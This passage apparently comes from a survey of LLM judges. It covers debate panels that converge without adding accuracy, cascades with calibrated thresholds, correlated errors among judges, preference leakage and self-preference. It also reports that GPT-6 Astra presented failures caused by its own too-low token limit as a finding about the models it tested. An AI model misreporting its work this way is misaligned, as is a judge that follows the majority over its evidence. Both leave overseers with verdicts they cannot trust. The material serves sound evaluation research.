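Here pₜ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round t. The result holds only if the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, as it does when they all start alike.

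The result follows almost directly from how the theoretical model treats evidence. Each time an agent gives an answer, that answer's count goes up by one, however good or bad the argument for it is, so a good argument cannot persuade more agents than a bad one. The proof shows that exchanging answers is not enough. It does not settle whether real models respond to the quality of an argument, although average accuracy in the experiments stayed roughly flat from round to round.

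Choi and colleagues then changed the debate rules to help correct answers spread. When they froze each agent as soon as it gave the correct answer, Qwen's average rose to 83% after five rounds, but this requires knowing the correct answer. One practical version let agents keep an answer that matched the previous majority, and another had them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both did better than ordinary debate, but on average neither beat the plain vote's 76.9%.

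Several replies accept the mathematics but change an assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate can raise expected accuracy if agents state their confidence, others give more weight to confident answers, and confident answers are more likely to be right. It also recommends more varied first answers, so that at least one agent is more likely to start with the right one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise what they read, and their beliefs drift towards the right answer as long as those criticisms favour it. A confidently wrong model would push the debate towards the wrong answer.

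*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. The two theorems don't conflict because they rest on different assumptions. *When Debate Helps* (2026) provides a practical counterexample to the martingale result. It found that debate with Qwen3-4B had a lasting advantage over voting, and that debate helped more when correct answers were present at the start but had not won the first vote. Debate can therefore help a correct minority prevail, but it is much less likely to help when nobody has proposed the right answer.

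### More information or more agreement

Judges nearly always agree more after a debate. Shu tested whether that agreement is a reason to trust the result more. Seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then over three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. The correct labels came from running the code against a full set of tests.

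On the 291 pieces of code with readable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% before the debate to 92.4% after three rounds. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds it was wrong on 22, and the judges were unanimous on all 22. The individual judges improved because nearly all of them now gave the majority's verdict, but anyone using the panel's verdict gained almost nothing and could no longer rely on dissent to warn of a possible error.

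To find the cause, Shu repeated the first round with parts of the debate removed. The table covers the 280 pieces of code that had readable verdicts in every version.

| What each judge received before its second verdict | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First verdicts, for comparison) | 43.2% |
| Only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with empty reasons | 78.2% |
| The others' real verdicts, no reasons | 89.6% |
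| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the convergence needed no discussion. When the judges saw random verdicts, 89.5% of their changes followed the random majority. Real reasons raised unanimity by only 4.3 points. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug dropped its objection, citing only the vote: "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

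The experiment dropped more than half of its 600 pieces of code because at least one judge's reply was unreadable, and the dropped pieces were disproportionately the contested ones. One judge caused most of the failures, and the pattern was the same without it. The judges also saw at most 400 characters of each other's reasoning, so longer arguments might have persuaded them more. Still, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) similarly found, with three other models, that debate brought limited gains in accuracy, more unanimous errors and fewer effective votes.

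A review adds information when the reviewer has something the first judge lacked, such as a source document, a test result or the ability to solve the problem. It can also help if the reviewer is more likely to accept a good argument than to be misled by a bad one. Neither is likely when copies of one model reread the same material. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied three GPT-5.5 agents (a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert) that debated whether a text supported a claim. Debate helped in some tasks and not in others, and it could not reveal a source that none of the agents had received.

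A developer can measure the effect of a review on a few hundred labelled cases by counting how many wrong verdicts it corrects and how many right ones it changes to wrong. A fair comparison is with a vote or average over the same number of independent calls and, if one model is stronger than the rest, with that model alone. The developer can also repeat the review with the first judge's verdict replaced by a random one, to see how much the reviewer simply follows the verdict it is shown.

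The order of the calls matters too. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Doing this for each judge in turn before the debate changed the majority's decision in 8 of 2,037 trials, each time correcting an error. It changed no decisions after any round of debate. After the first round, only two panel votes were still close enough for one judge to change the outcome, and after the second, none were. Outside evidence should therefore be added before the judges see one another's verdicts, and the system should store their first, independent votes.

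## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge or a person

Repeated calls, panels and debates usually put the same effort into every case, while escalation puts extra effort only into cases where the judge's confidence is low. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, it passes the case to a stronger model or a person. A chain of models that works this way, from cheap to expensive, is called a cascade.

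Coverage is the share of cases on which the system accepts the judge's verdict, and accuracy on accepted cases is the share of those verdicts that are right. If the judge's confidence reaches the threshold on 700 of 1,000 cases and 630 of those verdicts are right, coverage is 70% and accuracy on accepted cases is 90%. A higher threshold lowers coverage, but it raises accuracy on accepted cases only if the judge is right more often when it is more confident.

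*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on students' short answers to science questions. Qwen 2.5-72B graded each answer ten times using a rubric and a reference answer, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. With two labels (correct and incorrect), raising the threshold from 55% to 95% agreement lowered coverage from 98.2% to 85.6% and raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1%. With five labels, coverage fell from 92.8% to 54% and accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%.

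These figures also show how well agreement picks out mistakes. With two labels, the stricter threshold passed on another 12.6% of the answers, and the model had graded about 48% of those wrongly, twice its usual error rate of 23%. With five labels, the threshold passed on another 38.8%, and the model had graded about 47% of those wrongly. Its usual error rate on that task was 41%, so making ten calls per answer caught only slightly more mistakes than a random selection would have.

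### Where the confidence comes from

A judge's confidence can come from several sources.

- Stated confidence is a number that the judge writes when the prompt asks how sure it is.
- Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to its verdict before writing it.
- Agreement over repeated calls is the share of calls that give the same verdict, as in the grading study.
- Agreement among simulated annotators comes from Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*. The prompt shows the judge up to five of one person's past choices and asks it to predict that person's next choice. The system repeats this for up to five people and averages the probabilities.

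Escalation needs a confidence score that is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. A standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is useless. The first two columns below come from Jung and colleagues, and the third comes from *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026).

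| Source of confidence | GPT-4-turbo, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 14B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.550 | 0.490 | 0.450 |
| Token probability | 0.642 | 0.457 | 0.704 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.723 | 0.632 | 0.600 |
| Token probability averaged over both answer orders | not tested | not tested | 0.777 |

Simulated annotators did best in the study that introduced them but worse than plain token probability in the later one. Averaging over both orders of the answers, much as TrustJudge does, takes only two calls and lowers the judge's confidence when its two verdicts conflict.

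It is also unclear how much simulating real people contributes. When Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo examples with randomly assigned preferences, its AUROC on AlpacaEval was still 0.705, so most of the gain over token probability remained. But on a set of summaries, the random examples brought almost no gain.

Agreement across repeated calls misses systematic errors, and Lail found it a poor guide to where a judge needs help. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 hard science questions. Its agreement with itself correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for its stated confidence. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance.

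The models in the table are old, and stated confidence has improved since. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that, on summaries, stated confidence followed human ratings more closely with each newer GPT model, while scores computed from token probabilities fluctuated. But the prompts also differed in what they asked for, since one asked for a rating and the others for a true/false verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. When GPT-6 was asked to state a probability for each possible verdict, those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.894 on RewardBench and 0.907 on JudgeBench.

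Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never provided them, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.4 provides them only in some configurations. Judges' stated confidence is still often too high, but telling them in the prompt that they had been overconfident in the past reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by about four percentage points.

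### How *Trust or Escalate* sets the threshold

Accepting only verdicts with a token probability of at least 0.9 doesn't guarantee that 90% of them are right, so the threshold has to be set using labelled cases. When Badshah and colleagues applied this 0.9 threshold to MT-Bench, four judges were wrong on 18% to 25% of the accepted cases.

Jung and colleagues use a calibration set of about 500 pairs with human labels. The user chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable risk that an unlucky calibration set gives a bad threshold. The procedure has four steps:

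1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and take the calibration cases on which the judge's confidence reaches it.
2. Count the judge's disagreements with the human majority on those cases. From this count, use the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, with a chance of at most δ that the true rate is higher.
3. If the limit is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
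4. Stop when the limit exceeds α, and use the last threshold that passed.

Because the order of the tests is fixed and the procedure stops at the first failure, testing many thresholds does not weaken the result.

Suppose α and δ are both 0.1, and the judge disagrees with people on 16 of the 200 calibration cases that reach some threshold. That is 8%, but the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 11%, which is above α, so the threshold fails. Even a judge with no observed mistakes needs at least 22 accepted cases to pass, because a judge that errs 10% of the time would get 22 in a row right with probability 0.9²², or 9.8%, just below δ.

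The guarantee for the chosen threshold λ is

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. It concerns the average over accepted cases, so it says nothing about any single verdict. It does not promise any particular coverage either. If a judge's confidence is useless, the procedure may accept almost nothing.

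In the full cascade, Mistral-7B judges every case, GPT-3.5-turbo judges those where Mistral's confidence is too low, and GPT-4-turbo judges those where GPT-3.5's is too low as well. If GPT-4's is also too low, the case gets no verdict and could go to a person. The method calibrates each model only on the cases that reach it, and divides δ equally among the three. The cascade's rate of disagreement is a weighted average of the three models' rates, so if each model's rate stays below α, the cascade's does too.

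The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits into calibration and test cases. With δ at 0.1, at least 90% of the runs should meet the target.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Runs that met it | Coverage | Accepted verdicts by Mistral-7B | By GPT-3.5 | By GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 90.8% | 55.7% | 28.3% | 28.2% | 43.5% |
| ChatArena (chat answers) | 85% | 91.0% | 63.2% | 23.7% | 58.8% | 17.5% |
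| Auto-J (chat answers) | 80% | 90.2% | 42.6% | 49.3% | 21.8% | 28.9% |

GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of the ChatArena pairs. The cascade reached 85% agreement by leaving more than a third of the pairs without a verdict. The safety margin in the upper limit is worth having because, on TL;DR, a GPT-4 threshold based only on the observed disagreement rate gave 57.7% coverage but met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

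The saving depends on how the system measures confidence. On ChatArena, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much in OpenAI fees as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage was only about two points lower. Lowering the target to 80% cut the cost to 0.22 times that of asking GPT-4 and raised coverage to 77.6%.

### What the guarantee assumes

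The guarantee treats the majority human label as the truth. It also requires the calibration cases and the new cases to be independent draws from the same population. Developers often calibrate on the outputs of known models and then judge a new one, so the two sets may differ. Jung and colleagues tested this by using different models' answers for calibration and judging. With an 85% target, coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%, but 91.0% of runs still met the target. This was a fairly mild change, because the prompts for both sets came from the same source.

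*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system in which an unsure judge searches the web, judges again, and passes the case to a person if it is still unsure. With an error limit of 20%, adding the search raised Qwen3-8B's coverage of one question set from 7% to 82%. The researchers also tested another kind of change by repeating the searches three months later, again with the same questions and answers. Many of the search results were different, but the error rate stayed below the limit with the old thresholds.

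*SCOPE* gives a weaker guarantee, which limits the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) extends this kind of control from one judge to several. Both methods still need calibration cases that resemble the new ones.

### JEV-as-a-Judge

JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Li, Miao and colleagues compared it with 16 other judges. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6, and typically answered in 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds. Each of the two models was right on 92.5% of 1,500 RewardBench pairs. On JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out a result for itself, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%.

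In the cascade, JEV judges each pair in both orders, and the system averages the probabilities. If the larger average is at least 0.9, the system accepts JEV's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing that verdict. The researchers chose the threshold using 96 labelled pairs and fixed it before looking at the results for another 1,610.

| | RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | JudgeBench (270 pairs) | All 1,610 |
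|---|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 92.8% | 81.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-6 alone | 92.4% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| JEV, then GPT-6 | 93.7% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| Share passed to GPT-6 | 24.8% | 64.8% | 31.5% |
| Fee compared with GPT-6 alone | 27% | 67% | 41% |

The cascade's saving is more certain than its gain in accuracy. A member of the team re-examined disputed cases from a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs without seeing the labels or verdicts. With the corrected labels, GPT-6 was three points ahead of JEV on that sample, so the cascade's lead on that benchmark may come partly from faulty labels. A developer could also save money by switching to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 over the three public benchmarks at half the price.

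A threshold that works on one kind of case can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, the same rule gave a threshold of 0.7. The cascade then scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs.

The researchers therefore recommend collecting about 100 labels from each new task and accepting a threshold only if a cautious estimate of the loss in accuracy, allowing for the small sample, is at most two points. In simulations with GPT-6 as the stronger judge, thresholds chosen by the observed loss alone lowered accuracy by more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, compared with about 5% under the stricter rule.

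In a later live test of the stricter rule on 570 pairs from two new sets, JEV alone was right on 76.1% of pairs, while the cascade and GPT-6 alone were each right on 90.2%. The cascade sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the fee.

### A thousand cases

The results for the 1,610 pairs can be scaled to 1,000. JEV alone gets 909 right and 91 wrong. It is confident on 685 pairs and right on about 671 of those, or 98%. The other 315 contain 77 of its 91 mistakes, and GPT-6 gets about 263 of them right. The cascade's accuracy is coverage times accuracy on the accepted cases, plus the same product for the cases it passes on:

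0.685 × 0.980 + 0.315 × 0.835 = 0.934

The costs below use the prices above. The last row assumes that a person charges $2 per pair and judges 95% of the 315 pairs correctly.

| Arrangement | Right verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| JEV alone, both orders | 909 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 alone | 925 | $12 |
| JEV, then GPT-6 | 934 | $5 |
| JEV, then a person | 970 | $630 |

Having GPT-6 judge only the uncertain pairs, which are 31.5% of the total, costs 41% as much as having it judge all of them, because the uncertain pairs cost more than average. Having a person judge all 1,000 pairs would cost $2,000.

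The assumed 95% accuracy may be too high, because people also find the uncertain cases harder. On ChatArena, Jung and colleagues found that an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on the pairs their cascade judged, but only 82% did on the pairs it left unjudged. If the person in the example were right on 85% of the 315 pairs, the total would be 939, which is only five more than with GPT-6 and costs about $625 extra.

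### Confident errors

The system never passes on JEV's 14 confident mistakes, so they stay in the results whichever fallback the developer chooses. Even a perfect fallback would bring the number of correct answers to only 986.

Confident errors become more common when something misleads the judge. On RM-Bench, which varies the writing style of right and wrong answers, JEV erred on 1.5% of its confident verdicts when the right answer was more elaborate, and on 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. A threshold of 0.99 would have removed most of these errors, but it would have sent 76% of the pairs with an elaborate wrong answer to a stronger judge or a person. On 200 general answers without a reference, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but it was right on only 53.5%, and its AUROC was 0.498, so no threshold can help there.

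Agreement between models has the same weakness, since Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimous and wrong. Passing on more cases may not help much if the stronger judge makes the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) checked three inexpensive LLM judges on 84 of JEV's most confident errors on graded rubric criteria. The judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion, because the human raters had often disagreed.

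With those three models as fallbacks, a cascade that started with JEV never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the threshold on the test cases. On seven of nine test sets, the cascade still matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. GPT-6 was a more useful fallback on JudgeBench, where it correctly judged 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong.

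A developer can estimate how common confident errors are by sending a person the uncertain cases and a random sample of the accepted ones. In the example, a random sample of 100 of the 685 accepted pairs would contain about two of the 14 errors. Reviewing it would correct few of the errors, but would probably reveal a rise in the error rate on accepted cases to 10%.

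## Why added model calls share the errors they are meant to catch

Developers use model judges because human judgment is slow and expensive. But a judge can be wrong, so its verdicts need checking, and checking them by hand brings back the expense. Having a second model check them is cheaper, but that model can also be wrong, and so can a third model that checks the second.

Adding a checker can help, but how much depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the judge. Suppose a judge misses 20 of 100 flawed answers. A checker that also misses 20% of flaws, but independently of the judge, would miss only 4 of those 20. A checker that tends to miss the same kinds of flaw as the judge might miss 15. The two checkers could both have an overall miss rate of 20%, so a developer can't use that rate to work out how much a checker adds. The developer needs to measure how often the checker misses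 the flaws that the judge missed, which requires correct labels from outside the chain.

Independent errors are not enough if the checker can overrule the judge. If both are right on 80% of yes/no cases and the checker's verdict always wins, accuracy stays at 80%. The second call does reveal where the two disagree, but someone better informed then has to settle those cases. How much their agreement is worth depends on the correlation between their errors:

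| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.39 | 70.2% | 10.2% | 19.5% | 87.3% |
| 0.60 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 12.8% | 84.4% |

Kohli measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges on MNLI, and the highest for any pair was 0.60. At 0.60, two matching verdicts are only slightly more reliable than one. Judges with correlated errors also disagree less often, which can make them look more reliable than they are.

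A chain of model checks therefore adds little if the models share their errors, or if the checker is no better able than the judge to settle a disagreement. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

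### Models that make similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. Their measure of similarity, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), uses multiple-choice questions and has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the chance that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. If one model gives option A a probability of 0.8 and option B 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, this chance is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The researchers average it over all questions.

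The term c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If there are four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.7, c_exp is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies. An older measure, error consistency, also corrects for accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

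In the experiment, 39 models answered 8,707 hard questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine judges then decided, without a reference answer, whether each written answer was correct. Judges tended to accept a larger share of answers from models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and the share accepted.

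Some of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. Controlling for accuracy left a correlation of 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice version and Llama 51%. A likely reason is that a judge without a reference answer compares each answer with the one it would have given, so it accepts mistakes it would have made.

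Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Larger judges were less influenced by similarity, but the study does not establish whether this outweighs the greater similarity among strong models when a strong judge evaluates them. Its models are now old, and its results are correlations. To show causation, researchers would have to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

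Some evidence suggests that newer models share mistakes. In Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, AI agents carried out tasks that required them to follow company policies. When two models from different developers both failed a task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

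Shared errors can also be skewed toward one verdict. On the MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the errors were false verdicts of "contradiction", although contradiction was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. The judged text can also influence the judge, and any added model that reads it is open to the same influence.

### Judges and the models they helped to train

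Many developers train models on answers written by a stronger model. If that stronger model or a related one later serves as the judge, it may favour the trained model because that model has learned the judge's style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this bias preference leakage.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models judged the resulting "students" against one another. For two judges and their students, the leakage score is

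score = ½ · [(W₁ − A₁) / A₁ + (W₂ − A₂) / A₂]

where W₁ is the win rate that the first judge gives its own student, and A₁ is the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. W₂ and A₂ are the same figures for the other judge and student. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, but both could still be biased. The score measures how far two judges differ, so it would also be near zero if both favoured the same style.

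The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relation between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
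| Same family, different series (such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The score rose steadily as the share of training data from the related model grew, with no safe threshold. When the large models only chose between pairs of answers for the students to learn from, the score fell to 5.2%.

The judges did not need to recognise their students, because when asked to identify a student's answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse. But a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time, so the training had left detectable traces. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later run. Developers rarely publish the source of their training data, so a team that picks another company's judge cannot be sure it is unrelated to the model it judges.

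### Models judging their own work

A model that reviews its own work has to notice faults it missed while producing it, and even the best current models leave such faults. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot of these tests in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A model judge could easily repeat this mistake, because a reviewer that did not question the token limit would probably have accepted the finding.

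An AI judge that prefers AI-written text may be biased, or the text may be better. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge and former journal editors both usually preferred AI-written reviews of research papers to reviews by well-paid experts. Without the editors, the researchers could not have told whether the AI judge's preference was a bias.

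Much of what researchers have measured as self-preference may be uncertainty. A judge that cannot solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the judge's extra preference for its own answer. When they reproduced four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

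The table shows their results for six sizes of Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests.

| Judge | Chose its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

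The smallest models were close to guessing. The larger ones chose their own inferior answers less often, but more of their preference for them was specific to their own answers. These results cover one model family on one dataset, so the trend may not hold elsewhere.

The correction makes the models look less biased but no better at checking answers. A judge that accepts wrong answers because it cannot solve the problem will accept them from other models too. A second judge that cannot solve the problem is also likely to accept them, even if it comes from another developer and has no self-preference.

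Some models rate their own answers too low. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers of about equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders on 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43% for pairs of other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

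Using a judge from the same family as the judged model may not help. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did and favoured answers from its own family by about as much. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that also read images, also found a preference within the Qwen-based family. The preference varies by family, however. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), one small Gemma model overrated its own HealthBench answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers or one another's.

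### Can a better prompt break the circle?

In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, Laura Dietz argues that most single-prompt judges are circular. The judging prompt usually resembles the prompt that produced the answer, and the judge has the same blind spots as the model it grades, so it gives high scores that don't reveal the problem. Dietz compares this to a fifth-grader grading their own paper. She writes, "You cannot prompt your way out of this!" because she sees the problem as a limitation of current models, not of the rubric.

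That claim is too strong if taken literally, because a prompt can help a model use what it already knows. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points on RubricBench from rubrics it had written, and GPT-4 graded mathematics better when the prompt told it to solve the problem first. Neither judge received any outside information.

The results for self-preference and preference leakage are mixed. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked strongly biased judges which answer was better on each of five qualities and took the majority verdict, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges favoured their own answers just as much with a rubric as without one.

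Li, Sun and colleagues tested several remedies on pairs that people had labelled. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related student than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without any remedy, 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of cases lowered it to 7.3.

Prompting helped most when the prompt contained information from people, such as a human-written rubric or reference answer. Dietz's remedy also uses such information. People list the facts an answer must contain, and the judge model receives that list in its prompt and only checks whether the facts are there. Her argument is therefore strongest against prompts that add nothing the model did not already know, and much weaker against prompts in general.

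Circular judges can also be too harsh. In the cloud-security test, a checklist written by Claude Opus led another Claude model to fail 96% of correct reports. A developer who watches only for suspiciously high scores would miss such errors.

### Benchmarks with labels made by models

A developer may choose a judge by its score on a benchmark, but if models supplied the benchmark's labels, the score can miss errors that the judge shares with those models. The labels for the factual questions in RewardBench 2, for example, are those on which two language models agreed. Requiring agreement removes many errors, but not those the two models share.

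If two models each label 90% of true/false cases correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of cases and only 1.2% of the shared labels are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they agree on 92.8% of cases and 6.9% of the shared labels are wrong. Scored against those labels, a perfect judge would get only 93%, while a judge that made the same mistakes as the two models would get 100%. Keeping only the shared labels also drops the cases on which the models disagreed, which are likely to be among the hardest.

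Studies of bias can have the same weakness. Yang, Hu and colleagues used scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find answers of equal quality. This cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human labels. The two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.66. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed 79.8% of the time with the resulting decisions on whether two answers were equally good. If GPT-5 and Gemini both undervalue a model's answers, that model will seem to favour itself even when its preference for them is justified.

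Roytburg and colleagues also used a vote of three models to decide which AlpacaEval answers were inferior, so the same caution applies to the Qwen results above. Their mathematics and coding labels avoid this problem because they came from known answers and from running the code.

### When a checker is better placed

Model checks can still be useful, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check that answer is easy. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where a solution is easier to validate than to generate, though they warn that shared stylistic preferences may still affect the scores.

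The advantage exists when the answer contains something the checker can test directly, such as a worked calculation, a counterexample or a quotation. It largely disappears when the checker has to redo the work. A checker can notice that a security report omits a weakness only by finding that weakness in the company's accounts, which was the original task. A checker given a bare answer to a hard question also has to redo the work.

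A checker can also have a narrower task than the judge. Checking whether a report mentions a disabled log is easier than judging whether the whole report is good, and a small model may do it reliably. This helps only if the narrow question covers the flaw, so someone has to know in advance which flaws matter.

A reference answer helps the checker if it is correct and settles the point in dispute. A reference from another model helps only where that model is more reliable than the judge.

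The same applies to extra information, such as a source document or a test result. It has to be relevant to the disputed point, and the checker has to receive it directly rather than through the judge. A checker that reads only the judge's summary of a document cannot detect a passage that the judge left out.

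## Judges that gather evidence with tools

A judge with tools can run a program, open a file or search for a document, and so get information that no model supplied. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that such tools can fill. A judge confined to its prompt can't check whether code runs or what a file contains after an agent has edited it. It may also lack a fact it needs, such as the current prescribing information for a drug whose dosage it is checking. In both cases it can only estimate how plausible the text looks.

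### From one verdict to a series of checks

The survey describes a judge of this kind as a loop. The judge starts with the judged output and its instructions, s₀. At step t it chooses a check aₜ, receives a result oₜ, and adds both to what it already has:

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

It then chooses another check or stops and turns everything it has gathered into a verdict.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list and leaves the list unchanged. A model answers:

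```python
def median(xs):
    xs.sort()
    n = len(xs)
    if n % 2:
        return xs[n // 2]
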